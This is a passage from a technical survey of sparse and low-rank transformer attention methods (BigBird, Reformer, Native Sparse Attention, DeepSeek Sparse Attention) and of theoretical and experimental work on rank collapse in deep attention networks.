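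The proof rounds the input to a grid and then uses attention to give each token a code that is unique to that token in that particular input. Feed-forward layers finally turn each code into the required output. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, proved a similar theorem for any set of masks that meets three conditions:

- Every token attends to itself.
- A chain of direct links passes through all the tokens.
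- After some fixed number of layers, every token can draw on every other.

Only the last condition is strictly necessary, since a token's representation cannot depend on information that never reaches it. Window attention with a global token meets all three conditions, again without random links.

These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that it is a practical size. In the construction by Yun and colleagues, one step needs n/δ^(dn) layers, where n is the number of tokens, d is the number of components per token, and δ is the grid spacing. For ten tokens with one component each and a spacing of 0.1, that is 100 billion layers. Full attention needs just as many for this step, so the theorem gives little reason to prefer one mask over another at ordinary depths.

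Zaheer and colleagues also found a task that requires many more layers with sparse attention, which is to find the farthest vector from each of n vectors of length one. One layer of full attention can do this, but a sparse network with a number of links roughly proportional to n needs almost n layers. This result relies on the same assumption about finding perpendicular vectors as the lower bounds for exact attention.

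Random links performed less well in experiments by Yun and colleagues, who trained small models to copy a sequence of 127 symbols. With one attention layer, a model using a random mask with 90 percent of its links removed copied 33 percent of the symbols correctly, while one using a strided mask copied fewer than 1 percent. If each of the four heads had its own random links, the chance that at least one had a direct link to the right symbol was 34 percent, which may explain the 33 percent accuracy. With two layers, accuracy rose to 100 percent for the best strided version and 63 percent for the random mask. The random mask also did worse than the fixed patterns in language modeling, translation and sentence classification.

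### Hashing and clustering

Fixed and random masks ignore what the tokens contain. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, instead look for the keys most similar to each query, since these receive the largest weights. They use locality-sensitive hashing, which puts similar vectors into the same bucket with high probability. For b buckets, Reformer multiplies a vector x by a random matrix R with b/2 columns and takes the position of the largest entry:

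$$h(x) = \arg\max\,[\,xR;\; -xR\,].$$

In two dimensions, with R equal to the identity, the vector (0.9, 0.4) gives the list 0.9, 0.4, −0.9, −0.4 and goes into bucket 1. The vector (0.8, 0.6) also goes into bucket 1, while (−0.2, 0.9) goes into bucket 2.

Reformer uses a random matrix R to assign tokens to buckets, but which tokens are linked also depends on the text. A token's query and key differ only in length, so they always share a bucket. Reformer sorts the tokens by bucket and cuts the sorted list into equal chunks. Each token then attends to members of its bucket in its own chunk and the one before, and the computation grows as n·log n. Because a query would nearly always match its own key best, Reformer lets a token attend to itself only when it has no other option.

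Hashing sometimes puts similar vectors in different buckets, so Reformer can repeat it with several random matrices and combine the buckets. On a copying task with 1,024 tokens, a model trained with four rounds of hashing was 99.9 percent accurate with four rounds at test time and 91.9 percent with one. Sorted hashing is still in use. Heidari and colleagues use it to find the sharp weights that their mixed method computes exactly.

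Roy, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers*, replace the random hash with learned clusters. The Routing Transformer keeps k centroids, which move during training toward the queries and keys assigned to them, and a token attends only to tokens in the same cluster. Comparing n tokens with k centroids takes on the order of n·k·d operations, and attention within clusters of size n/k takes on the order of n²·d/k. The total is smallest when k is about √n, where it grows as n^1.5·d. In most of their models, half of the heads attend within clusters and the other half within a local window.

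To keep the clusters equal in size, each one consists of the n/k tokens closest to its centroid. A token can therefore belong to several clusters or to none. Roy and colleagues also replaced the clustered heads of one model with heads that attend to random tokens. On small images, the model with random heads scored 3.076 bits per value (lower is better), compared with 3.009 for purely local attention, 2.983 for full attention and 2.971 for the clustered version.

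### Native Sparse Attention and its successors

Clustering and hashing are awkward on current hardware, which reads neighboring memory locations much faster than scattered ones. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, therefore select whole blocks of neighboring tokens. Most of the group worked at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Their method computes attention in three branches and adds the results:

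$$o_t = g_t^{\text{cmp}}\,o_t^{\text{cmp}} + g_t^{\text{slc}}\,o_t^{\text{slc}} + g_t^{\text{win}}\,o_t^{\text{win}}.$$

- **Compression (cmp):** a small network turns each block of 32 tokens into one key and one value. A new block starts every 16 tokens, so the blocks overlap. The query attends to all the compressed blocks before it.
- **Selection (slc):** the weights from the compression branch also serve as scores for larger blocks of 64 tokens. The query attends to the individual tokens in 16 of these blocks, which always include the first block and two nearby ones.
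- **Window (win):** the query attends to the most recent 512 tokens.

The gates g are numbers between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the current token. Each gate has its own sigmoid function, so the gates need not sum to 1. If all three are 0.9, the total weight is 2.7, and the output is not an average. The branches also have separate keys and values, so no single attention matrix describes the layer.

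For the last token of a 65,536-token text, the method reads 4,096 compressed entries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 in total. The number of compressed entries grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the overall cost is still quadratic, but with a much smaller constant. At this length, Yuan and colleagues measured a ninefold speedup in the forward pass. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with this method from the start, and it averaged 0.469 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 0.437 for the same model with full attention.

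Choosing the top blocks is a yes-or-no step that provides no gradient for training. In Native Sparse Attention, the scores come from the compression branch, which also contributes to the output, so ordinary training still improves them. In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a separate scorer to imitate full attention, and the resulting model predicted text less well.

DeepSeek nevertheless returned to imitation in its next design. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects individual tokens. A small "lightning indexer" with its own queries and keys scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

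$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j}^{I}\cdot k_s^{I}\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights w depend on token t. The main attention then uses only the k tokens with the highest scores. According to *IndexCache* (2026), k is 2,048, and training has two stages. The indexer first learns to match the weights of full attention while the rest of the model stays frozen, and then the whole model trains with token selection on. With 131,072 tokens, the last token attends to about 1.6 percent of the text. The main attention's compute scales as n·k·d, but the indexer still scores all pairs of tokens, which takes a significant share of the total compute on very long texts.

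Later models shorten the list before searching it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) alternates between two kinds of attention. Compressed Sparse Attention merges every m tokens into one entry, selects k of these entries for each query and adds a sliding window. Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller V4-Flash model has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a list compressed 128 to 1. For 131,072 tokens, the compressed list has 1,024 entries, so the table of weights has rank at most 1,024. These heavily compressed layers resemble Linformer more than BigBird, and the model belongs to both families that Dong and colleagues contrasted.

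*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses sliding windows in its first two layers and a revised Compressed Sparse Attention with a hierarchical indexer in the other 38. Outside the main attention, the indexer accounts for the remaining quadratic computation. *AttentionIndex* (2026) reduces this computation with an inverted-file index, a standard search technique that sorts keys into groups beforehand so that each query searches only a few groups.

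| Method | Cost grows as | Local links | Random links | Depends on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | n^1.5·d | Yes | No | No |
| Longformer | n·w·d | Yes | No | No |
| BigBird | n·(w + r + g)·d | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reformer | n·log n | No | Only the hash is random | Yes |
| Routing Transformer | n^1.5·d | In half of the heads | No | Yes |
| Native Sparse Attention | (n²/16 + 1,536·n)·d | Yes | No | Yes, through selection |
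| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | n·k·d, plus n² indexer scores | Not guaranteed | No | Yes |

### Why a sparse matrix can have full rank

A matrix with few non-zero entries can still have full rank, as the identity matrix does. The positions of the non-zero entries determine how high the rank can be. A set of these positions in which no two share a row or column is called a matching, and for all but exceptional values of the entries, the rank equals the size of the largest matching.

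If the largest matching has k entries, the rank is at most k. By a theorem of Kőnig, a total of k rows and columns contain every non-zero entry, and each row or column adds at most one to the rank. The rank is also generically at least k. The k rows and k columns that the matching uses form a smaller matrix, whose determinant is a sum of products. One product multiplies exactly the matched entries, and no other product contains the same entries, so the determinant is zero only for exceptional values of the entries.

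Compare two masks for four tokens, where the first token is global and stars mark allowed entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} * & * & * & * \\ * & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ * & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ * & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} * & * & * & * \\ * & * & 0 & 0 \\ * & 0 & * & 0 \\ * & 0 & 0 & * \end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, the largest matching has two entries, so the rank is at most 2 no matter how many tokens we add. On the right, the tokens also attend to themselves, so the diagonal is a complete matching and the generic rank is 4.

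If every token attends to itself, the attention matrix is still invertible for almost all queries and keys, even though its weights are not independent, since they all come from the same queries and keys. Suppose the keys have length one and point in different directions, and each query is a large multiple of its own key. Almost all the weight then falls on the diagonal, so the matrix is invertible. Because the determinant is an analytic function of the queries and keys, it is also non-zero for almost every other choice of them. One exception is full attention over identical tokens, which has rank one. With a causal mask there are no exceptions, because the matrix is triangular with positive diagonal entries, as in the causal Linear Transformer.

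Random links alone do not guarantee full rank. If each of 4,096 tokens attends to only three random tokens, about 204 tokens (5 percent) are never chosen. Their columns in the attention matrix contain only zeros, so the matrix has rank at most about 3,892. Dong and colleagues associated randomness with higher rank, but the diagonal, where each token attends to itself, contributes more to the exact rank than random links do.

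In some published patterns, not every token attends to itself, so the attention matrix lacks a full diagonal. In the Sparse Transformer's fixed pattern, the head that reads only summary positions has non-zero entries only in those positions' columns. With 8 summary positions in each block of 128 tokens, a 4,096-token sequence has 256 such columns, so the rank is at most 256, the same cap as for a Linformer with k = 256. In a causal Reformer with one round of hashing, no token attends to the last member of a bucket, so each bucket of two or more tokens lowers the rank by one. A token that belongs to no cluster in a Routing Transformer has an empty row in the clustered heads. DeepSeek Sparse Attention can leave a token out of its own selection, but each of the first 2,048 tokens selects itself and every token before it, so the rank is at least 2,048.

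The stable rank depends more on how many tokens each row averages. If each of n tokens spreads its weight equally over w tokens, the squared entries of the attention matrix sum to n/w. The largest singular value is at least 1, because the matrix leaves the vector of all ones unchanged, so the stable rank is at most n/w for every such pattern, local or random. For 4,096 tokens that each attend to 513, the limit is about 8. A window that wraps around the ends of the text reaches this limit. Random links fall slightly below it, because some tokens receive more links than others, which pushes the largest singular value above 1.

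## First view: low-rank attention speeds rank collapse and random sparsity slows it

Dong and colleagues based their expectation about low-rank and random attention on their theorem that token representations can collapse faster than any fixed rate in networks made only of self-attention layers.

### Splitting a network into paths

A layer with one head turns the token representations X into PXW, where P is the attention matrix and W combines the value and output weights. A layer with H heads adds up H such terms. Substituting each layer into the next and multiplying out gives one term for every way of choosing one head per layer:

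$$X^{(L)} = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \left(P^{L}_{h_L}\cdots P^{1}_{h_1}\right) X \left(W^{1}_{h_1}\cdots W^{L}_{h_L}\right) + \mathbf{1}b^\top.$$

Dong and colleagues call each term a path. The matrices to the left of X mix the tokens, and the matrices to the right transform each token separately. The left-hand matrices have non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, and so does their product, so each path takes weighted averages of the tokens, as a deep single-head network does. The biases only add the same vector b to every token. The paths are not independent, because the attention matrices in each layer depend on the full output of the layers below.

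A skip connection lets a path bypass a layer. A network with six layers and two heads per layer has 64 paths without skip connections, each passing through six heads. With skip connections it has 729 paths, of which one bypasses every layer and 12 pass through a single head. Dong and colleagues suggested that the short paths keep token representations distinct in real transformers.

### The cubic step

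To see why a path loses token spread so quickly, write each token as a common vector x plus its own deviation, so that X = **1**xᵀ + R. Let M be the query weights times the transposed key weights, divided by √d_k. Leaving out biases, the scores are

$$XMX^\top = \mathbf{1}x^\top M x\mathbf{1}^\top + RMx\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}x^\top MR^\top + RMR^\top.$$

The first two terms add the same number to every score in a row, which doesn't change the softmax output. The third term is identical in every row, so it gives all tokens the same weights. Only the last term makes one token's weights differ from another's. It contains R twice, so halving the deviations reduces it to a quarter.

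The layer then applies these weights to the tokens. Because every row of P sums to one, PX = **1**xᵀ + PR, and the common vector passes through unchanged. The outputs of two tokens differ only by the difference between their rows of P, multiplied by R. That difference is already proportional to the square of the deviations, so the result is proportional to their cube. If s is the token spread, one layer gives at most c·s³, and L layers give

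$$s_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\, s_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Here β is an upper limit on the product of the sizes of the query-key weights and the value weights. The exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth, which is why Dong and colleagues call the collapse doubly exponential. With H heads per layer, c becomes H times larger. Each layer also multiplies the number of paths by H, but when the bound applies, each path shrinks enough to outweigh this.

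With c = 1, a spread of 0.5 falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and about 7 in a billion after three. If each layer instead reduced the spread to a quarter, it would still be about 0.008 after three layers.

A simple example of this feedback has two tokens with values r and −r, and all learned weights equal to 1. The first token's score is r² for itself and −r² for the other token, so its output is r·tanh(r²), which is close to r³ for small r. If r starts at 0.5, the first token gives itself an attention weight of 0.62 and the other 0.38, and the values become 0.122 and −0.122. In the second layer, the scores are 0.015 and −0.015, which give nearly equal attention weights of 0.507 and 0.493. The values shrink to ±0.0018 after that layer and to about ±6 × 10⁻⁹ after the third.

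If the two tokens start at 3 and −3, however, the scores are 9 and −9, and each token gives nearly all its weight to itself. The numbers start to fall quickly only after about a million layers. The cubic formula gives 27 for the first layer, which is not a useful bound because the tokens started at only 3 and −3. The bound guarantees a decrease only if c·s² is below 1. The proof also replaces eˣ with 1 + 2x, which is an upper bound only for x up to about 1.26, so the scores within a row must not differ much.

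Realistic inputs are far outside this range. If there are 128 tokens with 768 components each, and every entry of R is 1 or −1, the spread in the norm that Dong and colleagues use is √(128 × 768), or about 314. Then c would have to be below 1/98,304. They call their condition pessimistic and report collapse well outside it. Much of the evidence for collapse in trained networks therefore comes from the experiments.

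### Experiments on trained networks

Dong and colleagues measured the token spread in BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, both before and after training. They used 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies and divided the spread after each layer by the size of the representations. The tokens in all three models quickly became alike when the skip connections were removed, but not in the complete models.

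Removing skip connections from a trained network is a harsh test, because the MLPs then receive inputs very different from those they learned to process. The MLPs did little to slow the collapse, although the theory predicts that an MLP can slow it by stretching the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues cautioned that collapse would probably be slower if the networks were retrained without skip connections. They also concluded that LayerNorm plays no role, which later research disputes.

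A smaller experiment avoided this problem by training without skip connections from the start. A single layer learned to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, one step at a time. During training it received the correct positions at each step. Afterward it took its own output as input, which amounts to stacking the same layer many times. Without a skip connection or an MLP, the two points drifted together instead of following their arcs. The effect was weaker in wider layers and hardly visible at a width of 128. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the larger β of wider layers, which loosens the bound.

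They also tested how much individual paths contribute to a network's predictions. They trained transformers with six layers on three tasks:

- memorizing random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences
- sorting eight letters
- deciding which of ten points lie on the boundary of the smallest convex shape that contains them all

After training, they picked random sets of paths of the same length, added up their outputs and measured the accuracy of the sum. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorization, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the points, while long paths did little better than guessing.

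This fits the theorem, since a path whose output is the same for every token can't assign different labels to different tokens. But the experiment measured accuracy, not token spread, and the long paths may instead be weak because most of the gradient during training comes through short ones. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that residual networks, which need not contain any attention, depend mostly on short paths for this reason.

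### The remark about efficient transformers

Remark 1 directly follows the theorem for several heads, so it concerns networks without skip connections. Dong and colleagues write that in low-rank and kernel approximations, such as Linformer, the Linear Transformer and Performer, the paths "likely converge even faster to rank one" because the approximation imposes a low rank. They expect slower convergence in methods that compute only some entries of the attention matrix in particular patterns, "such as random patterns", because "randomization tends to increase the rank of the output".

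Dong and colleagues tested neither half of this remark, and all the networks in their experiments used full attention. Elsewhere in the paper they call their research "orthogonal" to low-rank and kernel approximations, because they study the rank of a network's output and not the rank of its attention matrix. Yet in the remark they draw a conclusion about the output from the rank of the attention matrix.

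The theorem doesn't establish this link, because the rank of P doesn't appear in its bound. The constant c depends on the weights, the head width and the number of heads. In the proof, collapse happens because the rows of P become nearly identical. If each row sums to one, a rank of one forces the rows to be identical, but a rank of two does not. In the earlier example, four tokens average within two separate pairs, and the pairs never merge. So collapse can still be slow when the rank is capped at 64 or 256, depending on the particular weights.

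The reason given for random sparsity slowing rank collapse has a similar gap. Dong and colleagues cite both BigBird, which has random links, and the Sparse Transformer, which has none, so randomness cannot explain slower collapse in both. A high-rank attention matrix also doesn't keep the rank of the representations high by itself. Nait Saada and colleagues set the attention matrix to the identity, which has the highest possible rank, and the representations still lost stable rank with depth. The identity doesn't mix tokens, so the loss comes from multiplying by one random value matrix after another, which pushes all tokens toward the same line without making them equal.

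### Small weights and layer collapse

The strongest theoretical support since 2021 for the first half of the remark comes from research on networks with small weights. A 2025 preprint considers networks of attention layers with skip connections in which every query, key and value matrix has size at most η. It proves that some single-layer network gives nearly the same output as the original network on every input, with an error of at most a constant times η times the size of the input. The preprint calls this layer collapse.

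The proof applies the 2021 argument to the part of each layer that the skip connection does not carry. With small weights, the attention in the first layer computes nearly the same vector for every token, and the skip connection adds this vector to the original tokens. With small query and key weights, the addition hardly changes the attention scores in the second layer, so that layer computes almost what it would have from the original input. The first layer is then unnecessary, and repeating the argument removes all layers but one. For inputs of ordinary size, η must be smaller than about 1/(number of heads × number of layers).

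*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) interprets this result as showing that skip connections protect a network from rank collapse only if the network's weights are also large. But a network can have layer collapse without rank collapse. If all value weights are zero, the skip connections pass the input through unchanged, so the network needs no layers, but its tokens stay exactly as far apart as they were in the input.

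Networks with slightly larger weights behave similarly. Each head outputs averages of the tokens multiplied by the value weights, so it can change the representations by at most η times their size. After L layers with H heads each, the total change is at most (1 + Hη)^L − 1 times the size of the input, or about 15 percent for 12 layers, 12 heads and η = 0.001. A one-layer network that copies its input therefore approximates the full network with an error proportional to η, for a fixed number of layers and heads. This calculation doesn't involve the rank of the attention matrix. The theorem is therefore good evidence that attention with small weights has little effect, but it doesn't show that the tokens in a network with skip connections become alike.

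Small weights also make attention easy to approximate at low rank. Alman and Song (2023), in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, prove that small query and key entries are enough for an accurate low-rank approximation of the exponentiated scores. Small query and key weights produce small entries, as long as the tokens are of moderate size. So low-rank approximation works best in the networks where attention brings tokens together fastest.

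Small weights can explain both observations, so they don't show that low-rank approximation speeds up collapse. Small weights make the scores in a row nearly equal, which brings P close to uniform averaging. Such a matrix mixes tokens quickly and is also close to a matrix of rank one, but neither property causes the other. Isolating the effect of the approximation would require comparing full attention with its low-rank version, using the same weights and tokens.

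An accurate approximation can't do much to the token spread in any single layer. Suppose the approximate matrix has rows that sum to one, and that the absolute errors in each row add up to at most ε. The common vector still passes through unchanged, so the error acts only on the deviations. If s now stands for the largest deviation and the value weights are 1, the bound for one layer changes from c·s³ to

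$$c\,s^3 + \varepsilon s.$$

With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, a spread of 0.5 falls to at most 0.13, then 0.0035, then 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The last figure is about 5,000 times larger than the 7 × 10⁻⁹ for exact attention. The error can reduce the spread in some cases, but it weakens the worst-case guarantee. If low-rank attention reliably makes tokens alike sooner, the cause must be a systematic tendency in its errors, such as smoothing out sharp weights, which the theorem does not address.

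Low rank can also be imposed on the weights instead of the attention matrix. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, found that reducing the rank of the attention weights slowed the loss of effective rank in untrained networks but accelerated it in trained ones.

Conclusions about small weights may also have limited relevance to current models. *Support Basis*, by Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, shows that the assumption of small entries rarely holds. For larger entries, Haverbeck and colleagues argue that fast approximations must exploit structure in the particular data, even when the algorithm can first spend a long time preparing the stored keys and values. Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, so it does not settle the question on its own. A low-rank method may still work well on a trained model with large weights, but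 the small-weights theorem doesn't apply to that model.

### Kernel attention and sparse masks

The first step of the 2021 proof discards every term that is constant within a row, which is valid because adding a constant to a row of scores does not change its softmax. Kernel attention lacks this property, since its weights are proportional to φ(qᵢ)ᵀφ(kⱼ) and adding a constant to all these products changes their proportions. The theorem therefore does not cover the Linear Transformer or Performer, although the remark mentions both.

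A similar argument can be made for kernel attention if all features are positive and each row is divided by its sum. When tokens are nearly alike, the feature vectors of two queries, or of two keys, differ by an amount proportional to the spread. After the division, two rows of the attention matrix differ only by a product of a query difference and a key difference. The step is therefore again cubic in the spread, with a constant that depends on the feature map. The constant is zero for a single feature. With more features, it can be larger or smaller than the softmax constant, so the argument doesn't show that kernel attention collapses faster.

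Recent linear-attention layers that don't divide by the row sum need a different theory, because they don't leave the common vector unchanged. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) extends the analysis of rank collapse from transformers to state space models, a family of recurrent networks closely related to linear attention.

The proof fails for sparse masks at a later step. In full attention, identical tokens produce identical rows of the weight matrix P, because every row covers all the tokens. With a sparse mask, each row covers a different set of tokens, so the rows of P never become identical, even if all scores are equal. The same is true of the causal mask, so the theorem doesn't cover models that generate text from left to right either.

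Without identical rows, the cubic acceleration disappears. Suppose six tokens form a ring, and each attends to itself and its two neighbors. As the tokens grow alike, every weight approaches one third, and the attention matrix's second-largest eigenvalue approaches 2/3. The slowest-shrinking difference between tokens then loses only a third of its size per layer, however similar the tokens have become. Starting from 0.5, three such layers leave about 0.15, compared with 7 in a billion in the example for full attention. This supports the expectation that sparse attention slows the collapse, but the ring has no random links, so the slowdown here comes from each token's limited reach.

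## Second view: the speed of mixing decides

In the ring, information from the opposite side takes three layers to reach a token. This suggests that collapse depends on how fast the layers mix the tokens, and that the exact rank of the attention matrix matters only if it affects that speed. Wu and colleagues proved a bound on collapse that covers nearly any mask and doesn't contain the rank.

### A bound for masked attention

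The theorem describes a network of single-head attention layers without skip connections, MLPs or LayerNorm. It has four conditions:

- Every token attends to itself.
- The query and key weights stay below a fixed size in every layer.
- The products of the value weights across layers also stay below a fixed size.
- The mask has at least one center node, a token that can influence all the others.

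The limits on the weights keep the scores in a fixed range, so the softmax gives every allowed link at least some smallest weight ε. If r is the radius of the mask, the token spread after t layers is at most

$$C\,(1-\varepsilon^r)^{t/r},$$

where C is a constant.

The reason is easiest to see if each token holds a single number. The center token's number reaches every other token within r layers, and each layer passes on at least a fraction ε of it. Tokens closer to the center can keep their fraction because every token attends to itself. After r layers, at least a fraction ε^r of every token's number comes from the center. The tokens have this part in common, so they can differ only in the remaining 1 − ε^r, and every r layers the range of their numbers shrinks to at most 1 − ε^r times its previous size.

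Suppose every token gives half of its weight to itself and half to one global token, which attends only to itself. Then r is 1 and ε is ½, so the bound on the spread halves in each layer. The spread itself also halves, because each token moves halfway to the global token. Yet this attention matrix is sparse and has full exact rank, however long the text is.

The table compares this matrix with three others for 1,024 tokens. Each network applies the same matrix in every layer, without value weights.

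| Attention weights | Exact rank | Second eigenvalue | Slowest difference left after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all tokens | 1 | 0 | None |
| Equal within each half of the text, with 1 percent going to the other half | 2 | 0.98 | 82 percent |
| Half on the token itself, half on one global token | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.1 percent |
| Equal on the token itself and its two neighbors in a ring | 1,024 | 0.99999 | 99.99 percent |

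One low-rank matrix mixes the tokens at once and the other takes hundreds of layers. The two full-rank matrices differ just as widely.

### Local masks, focused attention and expressive power

The bound loosens as the radius grows, so Wu and colleagues see local attention as a way to slow collapse as well as save computation. It also loosens as ε falls. For a given mask, ε is largest when all allowed weights are equal, so attention that focuses on a few tokens should keep representations distinct for longer. The softmax divisor √d_k also affects ε, since a larger divisor makes the weights more even and so raises ε.

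*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes the same pattern in graph neural networks, where each node repeatedly averages over its neighbors. Evenly spread weights make the nodes alike sooner than weights concentrated on a few neighbors. Concentrated weights only delay this, because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Graph networks rarely have more than six layers, partly because their nodes become alike.

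Faster mixing also means that a model needs fewer layers to meet a condition of the universality theorem by Yun and colleagues. The theorem requires that every token can eventually draw on every other, which takes at least as many layers as the diameter of the mask. But a mask with a small diameter also has a small radius, which makes it more prone to collapse. Longformer's global token, for example, shortens the paths between tokens but also gives all of them a common source in every layer.

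These conclusions compare upper limits, and a looser limit doesn't prove that collapse is slower. The limits can also be far from the true speed. With equal weights over 1,024 tokens, ε is 1/1,024 and r is 1, so the bound allows a factor of 0.999 per layer, which leaves up to 91 percent of the spread after 100 layers. But all tokens are actually identical after one layer. The bound is this loose because the proof counts only what the tokens receive from a single center, while under full attention all 1,024 tokens are centers. Adding up the shares from all n = 1,024 centers replaces 1 − ε with 1 − nε, which is zero. A related bound by Wu and colleagues, for networks with LayerNorm, does account for the number of centers.

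The bound is even looser for local masks. If each of 128 tokens attends to itself and one neighbor on either side, the radius r is 64 and ε is at most ⅓. Then ε^r is at most about 3 × 10⁻³¹, so the bound guarantees almost no collapse. With equal weights and random tokens, however, twelve such layers leave only about 30 percent of the spread.

The radius is also 1 for both full attention and the causal mask, so it does not distinguish them. If the tokens hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, equal weights under a causal mask turn them into 1, 1.5, 2 and so on. Each layer halves the range, whereas full attention with equal weights makes all the tokens identical after one layer.

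### Four masks on BERT

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of masks on BERT with 3,000 excerpts from Wikipedia, each 128 tokens long. They compared four masks:

- the complete mask, with radius 1
- the causal mask, with radius 1
- a sliding window of the token itself and one neighbor on either side, with radius 64
- a one-directional window of the token itself and the one before it, with radius 127

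In networks with only attention layers, the token spread fell exponentially under all four masks, but more slowly under the more local ones. This held for trained and untrained weights, and for untrained networks with 128 layers.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues found that a smaller divisor in the softmax, which sharpens the weights, slowed the early collapse. The effect was larger for global attention than for sparse masks, and in the first layers than in later ones. It probably shrinks in later layers because the tokens are already similar, so their scores are nearly equal and changing the divisor makes little difference.

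BERT was trained with full attention, so the other masks may disrupt it in ways unrelated to mixing. The untrained networks avoid this problem. Wu and colleagues also didn't divide the spread by the size of the representations, so anything that shortens all the vectors counts as collapse. The ranking of the masks is therefore more reliable than the measured speeds. The experiment included no random mask or low-rank method, so it supports only the claim that local windows slow collapse.

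*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) measures mixing more directly, by multiplying attention matrices together and tracking how fast the product approaches rank one. It compares softmax with Sinkhorn normalization, which alternately rescales the rows and columns until every row and every column sums to one. With matrices from trained transformers, the Sinkhorn products consistently approached rank one more slowly. This may be because, when every column sums to one, no single token can supply a large share of all the others, the way the global token does in the table.

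### Long texts and the spectral gap

Mixing can also speed up as the text grows longer. Nait Saada and colleagues bounded the second eigenvalue for random weights and perpendicular tokens, and also worked out the two largest singular values of the attention matrix. As the number of tokens n grows, the first approaches 1 and the second shrinks as 2σ/√n, where σ depends on the size of the query and key weights. They call the difference between the two a spectral gap. The matrix almost surely has full rank, but one direction, the plain average of all tokens, dominates the others.

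Nait Saada and colleagues call the consequence rank collapse in width, where "width" means the length of the text. For a long enough text, a single layer brings the stable rank of XXᵀ, the table of dot products between tokens, close to 1. They saw the same trend in untrained versions of BERT and related models on real sentences, even though real tokens are not perpendicular.

Measuring the stable rank of XXᵀ makes the collapse after one layer look more complete than it is. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the squares of all the attention matrix's singular values except the largest add up to about 1.7 at any length. The stable rank of the attention matrix, and of the token representations after one layer, therefore settles near 2.7. The stable rank of XXᵀ tends to 1 because its singular values are the squares of those of X. After one layer, two tokens typically have a cosine similarity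 of only 0.37, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

Nait Saada and colleagues model deep networks by drawing a new, independent attention matrix for each layer. In this model, the second layer makes the tokens nearly identical. After two layers, the differences between 1,024 tokens are about 5 percent of what the tokens have in common. For a text a hundred times longer, the differences are about 0.5 percent.

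The proof of the spectral gap treats the scores as independent, but all the scores in a row share the same query. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, kept this dependence and found a different distribution for the small singular values, but still confirmed that the largest approaches 1 and that almost all the others are of order 1/√n. Hayase and Karakida (2026) extended the analysis to several heads in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*. Their estimates also imply that every singular value after the first shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

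Both analyses let the head width grow in proportion to the length of the text, but in real models it is fixed. With a fixed width, the second singular value stops shrinking at roughly one over the square root of the width. For a width of 64 and scores with a standard deviation of 1, that is about 0.125, which still leaves a large gap between the first and second singular values.

Trained networks are harder to analyze. Li and Yao (2026) argue in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* that independent scores don't reflect the structure of trained transformers. Their model replaces the score matrix with a diagonal matrix of its singular values before applying the softmax. A token whose value is well above log n then attends almost only to itself, while a token whose value is well below log n averages over all tokens. If the number of large values is fixed and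 the rest are bounded, the stable rank stays bounded for full attention but grows with log n under a causal mask. The model is an idealization because moving the singular values to the diagonal changes how the softmax acts on them.

The causal mask keeps its advantage even when all scores are zero. In that case, the full attention matrix has rank one. Under the causal mask, each token averages over itself and all earlier tokens, so the squared weights in the matrix add up to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, or about 7.5 for 1,024 tokens. The largest singular value is at most 2, so the stable rank is at least 7.5/4, or about 1.9.

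### Removing the uniform part

Nait Saada and colleagues propose subtracting 1/n from every entry of the attention matrix:

$$A^\perp = A - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

In their random networks, the stable rank of XXᵀ then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of falling to 1. The change also slowed but didn't stop collapse with depth, and it slowed the growth of the gradients. Deeper layers of real attention had several outlying singular values, but removing all of them worked little better than removing only the uniform part. If attention is exactly uniform, subtracting the uniform part makes the layer output zeros.

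This remedy raises the stable rank of the attention matrix but lowers its exact rank. Every row of A⊥ sums to zero, so a matrix of rank n becomes one of rank n − 1. For given attention weights, the token spread doesn't change, because the subtraction removes the same vector, the mean of the values, from every output. The differences between tokens therefore make up a larger part of the representations. This matters in a full transformer because LayerNorm rescales each token, and it enlarges the differences once the large common vector is gone.

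Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one softmax matrix from another, works for a similar reason. *Integral Transformer* (2025) compares this design and two related ones with ordinary softmax in trained models of 125 million and 1.2 billion parameters. In the last few layers, all three had attention matrices of higher effective rank than softmax for more than half of the texts, but the advantage was smaller in the larger model. The comparison doesn't show whether the token representations stayed further apart.

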